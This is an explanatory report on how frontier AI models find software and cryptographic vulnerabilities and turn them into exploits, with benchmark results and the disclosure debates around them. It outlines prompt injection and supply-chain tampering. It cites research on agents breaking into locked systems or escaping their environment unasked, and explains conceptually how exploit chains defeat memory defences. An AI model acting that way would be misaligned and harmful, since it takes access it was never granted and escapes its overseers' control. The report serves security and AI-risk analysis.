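# AI-enabled cyberweapons and new vulnerabilities in networked systems: the misuse risk from frontier models

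## What is an AI-enabled cyberweapon, and what is being claimed?

A cyberweapon combines an exploit, which gives an attacker access to a computer system or control over it, with a payload, which then carries out the theft, spying, disruption or destruction. It is AI-enabled if an AI model helped to find the weakness it exploits, write the code or run the attack. Criminals and intelligence services built cyberweapons for decades without AI. The current concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train them to write and repair software, and the same skill can be used to attack it.

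In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) jointly warned that new AI models were about to make offensive hacking much stronger, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). They said assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in "months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI* covers an open letter from the same year with more than 100 signatories. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

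Warnings are weak evidence of what the models can do, and two of the letter's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, sell those models. The warnings also combine several claims, which are easier to distinguish by looking at a 2017 attack that did not involve AI.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a piece of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands money to release them, began to spread around the world. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack's effects on hospitals by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

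WannaCry depended on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The flaw was in the part of Microsoft Windows that computers use to share files within an organisation. An attacker could trigger it by sending a specially formed message to an affected machine, without anyone at that machine clicking on anything. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The exploit WannaCry used, EternalBlue, was one of several stolen from the US National Security Agency, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), published two days after the attack.

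Until Microsoft learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the system's maintainers do not know about it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the flaw became an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix that many systems have not installed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the stolen exploit on the internet on 14 April, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017). Somebody used it four weeks later.

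WannaCry's payload encrypted the victim's files, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and displayed a timer and a demand for $300 in the digital currency Bitcoin. Microsoft's analysts regarded this part as ordinary, but the way WannaCry spread was unusual. Most ransomware of the time arrived by email and did nothing until somebody opened it. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Each infected computer searched its local network and random internet addresses for others with the same flaw to infect. The program also tried to contact a particular web address before doing any harm, and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher used this "kill switch" on the first evening, and machines infected afterwards kept their files.

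Every organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) that WannaCry infected was running Windows without the fix, or a version too old to receive one. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix had been available for 59 days, and the NHS's own IT body had sent out alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install it. The health department had no formal way of checking whether they had done so. Before the attack, the IT body had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed. WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of devices and disrupted another 46. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five trusts had to send ambulances elsewhere.

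The attackers achieved all this without discovering a flaw themselves. They attached unremarkable ransomware to a public exploit, and a patch released two months earlier would have stopped it. So the harm a cyberweapon does can depend more on how many machines are unpatched than on how original the weapon is.

### The stages of an intrusion, and what an agent needs

Intrusions into an organisation tend to follow an order. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, learning which machines, programs and people the target has. The attacker then gains initial access through an exploit, a stolen password or a deceptive email. This usually provides only an ordinary user's account with few rights, so the attacker tries to obtain an administrator's account, a step called privilege escalation. The attacker also moves from the first machine to others on the network, which is called lateral movement,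 until they reach their objective, such as copying a database or encrypting files. Security specialists use more detailed versions of this sequence. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, builds on two of them: the seven-stage Cyberattack Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that defenders have observed in real attacks.

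WannaCry went through every stage of an attack in order without a human operator. It scanned at random instead of doing reconnaissance, and its exploit ran code in the core of the operating system, so it needed no separate step to gain privileges. But the program could attack in only this one way, which failed on updated machines. Intruders who want something specific from a particular network repeatedly encounter passwords, firewalls and undocumented machines, and a person has to examine each obstacle and decide what to try. Rodriguez and colleagues use "bottleneck" for a stage where attackers commonly get stuck, and they measure it by the time, effort and knowledge it requires and by how hard the attack is to repeat on many targets.

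An AI agent might do some of that work. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a command line and acting on the results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines agents similarly but adds that people intervene relatively little while the agent works. The model reads its goal and writes a command, such as one that lists the computers on a network. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command.

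To hack, an agent needs a model that knows enough about computer systems, and it needs tools. Testers give it a command line and standard hacking software, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The agent also needs a token budget, which is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) it may read and write during one attempt. Scan results, source code and failed attempts all use up the budget, so an agent can run out of tokens and fail while it still has sensible things to try.

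A model's measured hacking ability therefore depends on the software around it and on the type of test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the research, outside testers using better surrounding software have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than tests before release had shown. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must reach a set goal. This is closer to a real intrusion, though the Frontier Model Forum cautions that ranges may have no defenders.

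### From a forecast to company policy

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was the first full statement of the concern. The report, by 26 researchers, grew out of a workshop held at Oxford three months before WannaCry. The researchers started from a few general properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and with more computing power it can do the task many more times. Software and research findings also spread easily. The researchers inferred that more people would be able to carry out a given attack, at a higher rate and against targets that had not previously been worth the effort.

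Brundage and colleagues' clearest example is email fraud. A message written for one victim works better than a mass mailing but requires research on that victim, so attackers have had to choose between tailoring their messages and sending many of them. Automating the research reduces the need to choose. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to have the same effect on most kinds of cyberattack that require skilled labour.

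Brundage and colleagues also wrote a story about ransomware that they named WannaLaugh. In it, researchers use neural networks to improve fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program masses of odd input until something breaks. Large companies and some governments use the method first, and become safer. After a year or two, organised criminals adopt it and keep their ransomware supplied with dozens of new exploits. Up-to-date computers mostly resist the attacks, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Apart from the steady supply of exploits, the story closely resembles the WannaCry attack, including the approximate size of the ransom. Brundage and colleagues presented it as an illustration and said it might not become technically possible within the five years they considered. They also left open whether attackers or defenders would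 gain more in the long run.

By 2023 the discussion had moved from forecasting to measurement. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers test models for nine dangerous capabilities. The first on the list, cyber-offence, covers discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions inside a network while evading detection, and, for a model that works as a coding assistant, planting subtle bugs for later use. The paper also proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. Extreme harm here means something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars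 in damage.

This cautious rule assumes a determined attacker, so a model can count as dangerous before anyone has used it to do harm. Companies have since adopted much of this approach in their policies. By February 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had published a safety framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks generally set capability thresholds at which further safeguards apply.

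### Three claims that can come apart

The current warnings rest on three claims: AI creates new kinds of weapons, it lets more people carry out existing kinds of attacks faster and more cheaply, and it adds vulnerabilities to networked systems.

"Weapons that did not exist" could mean new exploits or new kinds of attack. An exploit for a previously unknown flaw is a new weapon, even if it works like many earlier ones. New kinds of attack are much rarer. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled up existing methods. Its closest example of a new kind of attack was experimental malware that, while running, has an AI service write code to evade antivirus software. The malware stops working once the provider suspends the attacker's account. That assessment is now ten months old. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos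 models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities, which The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) gives as background to the Five Eyes warning. Finding unknown flaws supports the claim that AI can help produce new exploits, but adds little support for the claim that it can produce new kinds of attack.

The second claim is about uplift, the improvement in an attacker's results that comes from having AI. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, where people manage attacks that were beyond them, from throughput uplift, where attackers do more of what they could already do. Both follow from what they call the cost collapse argument. Finding a zero-day can take specialists months. If a model does much of that work, the cost falls, and so does a barrier that used to keep less skilled attackers out. The argument's weakness is that making one stage of an attack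 cheaper helps only if that stage was holding the attacker back. Attackers who already have a working exploit, as those behind WannaCry did, gain little from a cheaper search for flaws.

The third claim is that AI products create new weaknesses, which attackers can exploit without using AI themselves. An organisation that connects a model to its email and databases gives intruders a new target. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it follows them. An attacker can also tamper with a model before an organisation installs it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they trust. Company policy is less useful here. The cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum lists for its members all concern attacks and fraud, rather than weaknesses that AI products introduce.

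If a model had assembled WannaCry from its public parts for someone who could not program, the second claim would be true of that attack and the first would be false. The third claim could be true even if no model could hack anything.

### What "unguarded" means

The warnings are about models without effective safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop harmful use. The developer may never have added safeguards, they may fail, for instance when a user disguises the purpose of a request, or somebody may have removed them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and alter it, so users can train away its refusals and work offline, where no provider sees them.

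These cases matter when interpreting test results. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find the most it can do, and again afterwards. The first result indicates what someone could do after bypassing or removing the safeguards, and it overstates what an ordinary customer could get. Safeguards are particularly hard to apply in this field because a request to find a program's flaws can look the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or a thief.

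### Misuse and unrequested action

In the cases so far, a person has always intended the harm. Brundage and colleagues considered only such cases and left unintended harm to other research. Shevlane and colleagues covered both people misusing a model's capabilities and the model using them harmfully when nobody asked it to. For example, an agent told to finish a task might break into a locked system it encounters along the way. Shevlane and colleagues also list a model escaping the environment it runs in by exploiting a vulnerability there, which could happen without a user requesting it.

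An agent needs the same skills to attack a network whether a user directs it or it acts unasked, so a test of whether it can move through a network is informative about both cases. The remedies differ because refusals and account bans target users with bad intentions, and there may be no such user when a model acts unasked. Developers then have to rely on training, on monitoring the agent's actions, and on limiting what it can access.

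Prompt injection belongs with misuse because whoever planted the instructions intended harm, even though the agent's user did not. A check on the user would find nothing wrong.

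## Can AI find flaws that nobody knew about?

AI agents have found thousands of vulnerabilities that the maintainers of widely used software did not know about, and some of these flaws were more than twenty years old. It is less clear exactly how many there are, or how many are serious, because people have checked only a minority of the reports. In December 2026, two AI companies also said that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption. Such weaknesses are much harder to fix than flaws in software.

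### Reading, scanning and fuzzing

The oldest way to look for flaws is to read the code. A reviewer asks what would happen if some input broke an assumption the programmer made. This can find very subtle mistakes, but it is slow, and a web browser has tens of millions of lines. Static analysis covers more code by using a program to scan the source, without running it, and flag patterns that are often dangerous, such as copying data into a fixed-size space without checking its length. It also flags a lot of harmless code, because it often can't tell which values will occur when the code runs.

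Fuzzing tests a program by bombarding it with odd input. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and alter it further, millions of times. A crash proves that something is wrong, but fuzzers are bad at finding flaws that need one particular, very unlikely input.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to process video. The model found it even though researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that whole papers deal with how to do it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture, with one number reserved to mean "no owner". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice ever gets that number. In a frame with tens of thousands of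 slices, one does, and the decoder then writes outside its own memory. A fuzzer making random changes to ordinary videos would almost never produce such a frame, but a reader who understands what the reserved number is for can work out that a slice might be given the same number.

### An agent's search, step by step

An agent can read code like a reviewer and run the program like a fuzzer. Carlini and colleagues used a simple setup, with the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet.

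The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or interprets data from the internet gets a 5. Many agents then work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each agent gets its own file so that they don't all find the same bug.

Each agent gets about a paragraph of instructions, which amount to a request to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that the program uses a length received from the network without checking it. It then builds an input that should cause trouble if the hypothesis is right, and runs the program on it. If nothing happens, the agent can add debugging output, see where its expectation was wrong, and try again. It finishes by either reporting that it found nothing or writing a bug report with steps to reproduce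 the problem.

The last step is sorting the reports. If two different inputs crash a program at the same faulty line, they count as one flaw. Another agent judges whether each reported bug is real and interesting, which removes valid but trivial problems. Human specialists then check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the maintainers.

The confirmation step matters most, because language models can write fluent, detailed descriptions of flaws that don't exist. For errors in handling memory, testers can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and halts it when it touches memory it shouldn't. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the report is. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory errors partly because such errors are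 easy to check.

Other flaws don't cause a crash. If a website lets one customer read another's invoices, a tester has to know who is meant to see each invoice and write a check for that rule. Even when a flaw does cause a crash, the crash proves that there is a bug but is little evidence that an attacker could use it. Carlini and colleagues, for example, thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

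### What a confirmed flaw costs

Suppose one run costs c, and a share p of runs (the hit rate) ends in a confirmed flaw. Suppose also that each confirmed flaw comes with f false reports, and that checking a false report costs v. Then:

**cost per confirmed flaw = c / p + f × v**

As a purely hypothetical example, if a run costs $20 and one run in 50 succeeds, the search costs $1,000 per flaw. If there are four false reports for each real one, and a specialist spends $150 of time on each false report, the total rises by $600 to $1,600. A crash check that cuts false reports to one for every ten real flaws lowers the cost of reviewing them to $15 per flaw and the total to $1,015.

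Now suppose a better model succeeds in one run out of 10. The search falls to $200 per flaw. Without the crash check the total is $800, and three quarters of that is the cost of checking false reports. So as models improve, human checking takes up more and more of the cost. (The formula is also generous, since it leaves out the time people spend on reports that turn out to be true.)

Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If there were 40 findings, the average cost was less than $500 each, not counting the cost of reviewing the reports. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

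An attacker can stop at the first useful flaw, while a defender wants to find every flaw and has to report each one responsibly.

### From planted flaws to real ones

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing and static analysis. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 genuine flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

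Planted flaws are artificial, but the organisers know how many there are, so they can count the misses. Nobody can do this for ordinary software, and none of the larger totals since then include an estimate of how many flaws the models missed.

In November 2024 Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The agent started with recent changes to the code and looked for problems similar to ones that developers had already fixed. SQLite's developers repaired the flaw on the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then tried to find it again by fuzzing, but failed after 150 hours of processor time. By August 2025 Google had reported a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software.

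In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public.

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start, which was normally harmless. Mythos Preview found a second mistake in code that seemed impossible to reach, because reaching it required one number to be below one limit and above another at the same time. But the comparison gave wrong results for numbers that were extremely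 far apart, and the missing check let such numbers in. Reviewers had read this code for decades. Each mistake looks harmless on its own, but together they let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

At first, Anthropic could offer little more than a few good examples, which weren't enough to establish how many flaws had been found. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that it can later prove it already had them. This guards against inventing a discovery afterwards, but nobody can judge the flaws from the fingerprints in the meantime.

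Better evidence came in May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, rated 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the rate of false reports was lower than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. These organisations' numbers deserve more weight than Anthropic's estimates because they know their own code and must use their own staff to fix the flaws.

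Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were correctly rated high or critical. Anthropic extrapolated to nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total, assuming that reviewers would confirm the remaining 4,450 at the same rate. That assumption may not hold if reviewers took the clearest cases first.

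The model also looks worse at judging severity in the larger sample. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with its rating on 89% of 198 reports. In May, about three in ten of the valid flaws it had rated high or critical turned out to be milder than that.

Later totals are larger and harder to check. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. Outsiders can examine only the open-source part, for which Anthropic publishes a running list that had 37,966 entries on 2 November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the list omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

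### Whether it takes a frontier model

Some critics argue that Mythos Preview is less special than it appears, because much smaller models recognise the same flaws when shown the relevant code. This is plausible, and if Mythos Preview had no advantage over smaller models, keeping the strongest models from the public would achieve very little.

But showing a model the right code removes a large part of the task. As another illustration, suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which five are flawed. If a small model flags 90% of the flawed functions but also 10% of the sound ones, it produces about 1,000 false reports along with four or five true ones. At $150 to check each report, the checks cost roughly $33,000 per real flaw found. A test that shows the model only flawed functions can't reveal this problem.

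A crash check could rescue the small model by throwing out most of the false reports automatically. It would then have to write inputs that really trigger each flaw, which is harder than pointing at a suspicious line. Carlini and colleagues tested this ability on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, with one attempt at each. On a five-step scale of severity, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 reached the lowest step 150 to 175 times and the second about 100 times. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on those two steps. That is a substantial lead, though the older models were far from useless. (The lead is much bigger for building exploits, which the next section covers.)

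Anthropic accepts a weaker form of the objection. It wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. It also did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which other developers also want. Restricting one model therefore gives defenders a head start on the hardest flaws, but probably a short one.

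### Whether the reports are worth reading

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, were already complaining about machine-written reports of bugs that didn't exist. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks Project Glasswing has made the problem worse. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. These are about 0.5% of the year's entries, and he found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442.

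Those figures are a poor measure of what the model found. By KIberblick's count, Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the flaws to maintainers, in 680 projects, and not every repaired flaw gets a catalogue entry. Attackers' lack of interest is also weak evidence, because a fix is usually available by the time a flaw enters the catalogue.

Garrity's point about quality is stronger. Anthropic says 94.2% of reports were valid, but KIberblick found that this rate covers only the 6,376 reports that outside firms had checked, about 17% of the total. The rate also counts duplicates as valid, along with flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. By November the list had 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. Counting duplicates makes sense as a measure of the model's accuracy, since they describe real flaws, but they are useless to the maintainers who have to read them.

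The most awkward case for Anthropic is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that after hours of checking, only one of five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview held up, as a low-severity flaw. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports published by curl, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Six of the 25 decided reports were therefore valid, or 24%, far below 94%.

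One reason is probably that people have already searched curl so thoroughly that few real flaws remain, so even a careful search returns mostly false ones. The other is that nobody checked the reports before sending them. VulnCheck connects the later curl reports with a scanning service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects in October. The service had generated over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. Nearly 5,000 reports went to maintainers unchecked, at the projects' request.

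Maintainers can also disagree with an AI's severity ratings. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, and the maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. When nearly every flaw is rated high or critical, maintainers can't use the rating to decide which report to read first.

AI-generated reports that specialists have checked are not worthless, but some of the unchecked ones nearly are. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to play down AI's findings, but its figures match Anthropic's own list. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, checks every finding before reporting it, and projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and sending out unchecked reports shifts that work to maintainers. Many of them already have too little time to deal with real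 flaws, as a later section discusses.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Mythos Preview also found a programming mistake in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to forge the certificates that browsers use to check that a bank's website is real. The developers fixed the mistake.

Encryption can also fail when the code has no errors. Each method relies on a mathematical problem that people believe is too hard to solve in practice. For RSA, one of the most common methods, the problem is splitting a very large number into its prime factors. A faster way to solve a method's problem would weaken every product that uses the method, and the only complete remedy would be to replace the method everywhere.

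In July, Anthropic published two results of this kind, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is a better attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. Some results in this field are much easier to check mechanically than others. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The AES result is a subtle gain in speed, which is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that it proves the theorem that matters.

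On 30 November Anthropic published another attack, on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency cited other discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately to the government.

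Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They did not name any encryption methods and said they would not publish how they had made the discoveries.

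There is good evidence that the weaknesses exist. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the discovery concerns RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic. The severity of the weaknesses is much less certain. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This claim goes well beyond the joint statement, and outside cryptographers cannot check it.

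The companies and the NSA may also have disagreed about whether to continue the work. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports that the government asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The joint statement neither mentions a request nor announces a pause.

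Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so she thinks fewer attempts would leave less reason to trust it. She also thinks nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few companies. Fortune disclosed alongside her article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

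Her article doesn't really answer the best reason for slowing down, which is that a spy can steal a weakness written up inside an AI company. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could do this. If rivals are years behind, finding the weakness early may create the danger it was meant to prevent, but if they are months behind, a pause mostly deprives defenders of warning. Nobody outside the companies and the agencies can say which is closer to the truth, though two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could.

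A software flaw usually stays secret for about 90 days while somebody writes a fix, but replacing an encryption method takes far longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems to new encryption, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Changing the encryption method later does not protect data they have already copied.

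## Can AI turn a flaw into a working weapon?

The best AI models can turn many software flaws into exploits that give an attacker control of a program, and sometimes of the whole computer. In May 2026, only one of the nine models in a university test could do this regularly against a web browser's JavaScript engine. By November, an OpenAI model had produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system. In outside testing, models have failed to exploit the most heavily defended targets, and the malware that attackers have made with AI is much less impressive than the exploits.

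### From a crash to control

Many serious flaws are memory errors. Programs in languages such as C keep their data side by side in numbered memory locations, and one item can overwrite the next unless the programmer adds a check. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites whatever comes after it. The damaged data often makes the program crash, which is disruptive but doesn't give an attacker control.

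To get further, the attacker has to choose what the program overwrites. Exploit developers try to build two tools, called primitives, that let them read and write memory at locations they choose. Some locations hold the address of the instructions the program will run next. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the program run different instructions. This is called code execution, and it lets the attacker do anything the program has permission to do.

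An attacker who exploits a flaw in a browser may not gain much access. A browser runs the code in web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process that can't open the user's files or start other programs. To get out, the attacker usually needs another flaw, in the part of the browser or operating system that enforces the restrictions. Even then, the attacker has only an ordinary user's rights. An attacker can gain administrator rights, known on Linux as root, by exploiting a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

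Software makers have added defences at every step. Compilers can place a secret number, called a stack canary, next to the address that a function will return to. An overflow that reaches the address also overwrites the number, which causes the program to shut down. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves a program's code and data to new locations each time it starts, so an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know where to write. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge, keeps its objects in a separate region of memory called a "cage". Objects in the cage refer to things outside it through a table instead of by address, so corrupting one of them doesn't immediately expose the rest of the process.

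Attackers therefore tend to chain several flaws. One might reveal an address and defeat ASLR, another might let the attacker write to memory, and others might let the attacker escape the sandbox and compromise the kernel. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had written a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. Fixing any one of the flaws in a chain can break the whole attack.

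### Tests on known flaws

Finding bugs has required few resources for years, at least in the Linux kernel, where fuzzers search for new ones every day on ordinary hardware. Turning a bug into an exploit is a separate step, as *Automating Kernel Vulnerability Discovery and Exploit Generation* explains. Researchers automated parts of exploit writing long before language models, with systems such as AEG in 2011 and Mayhem in 2012. But Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that such systems often assumed a particular type of flaw or needed some defences turned off.

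By 2024, Fang and colleagues were studying whether language models could exploit published flaws, according to *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026). The best agents exploited up to 13% of the 40 web application flaws in CVE-Bench, a 2025 test. Other tests counted a crash as a success, which leaves out most of the work of building a working exploit.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far models get through the steps from a flaw to a working exploit. They took 41 known flaws in V8, left its normal defences on, and gave each model the source code and the patch that had fixed the flaw. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The grading software tests whether a model can read memory by hiding a random number there and checking whether the exploit returns it,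 so a false claim of success earns no credit.

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws five of the models took to each step.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's cage | Reached memory outside the cage | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
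| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads the public models by much more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The public models could often trigger a flaw, and the better ones gained some control inside the cage, but they almost never got out. Mythos Preview's success rate also dropped most at that step. GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley let it use OpenAI's coding software. Running out of turns doesn't seem to explain the failures, since models got stuck with very different numbers of turns left.

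An average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. The gap suggests that the model is already cheap for this work, although a bounty isn't the same as the cost of a specialist's time.

ExploitBench stops once the attacker's code runs in V8. In a real browser, that code would still be inside the sandbox around the whole process, so none of this would be enough to take over someone's computer through Chrome.

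Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of software, using 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent received an input that triggers it and had two hours to develop that input into an exploit that retrieves a hidden value. With the main defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

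Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and reran the tasks each agent had solved. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The weaker models' totals all fell to zero. The defences, many of them decades old, stopped most of the exploits. When the strongest models got past them, they mostly used tricks that human attackers already knew.

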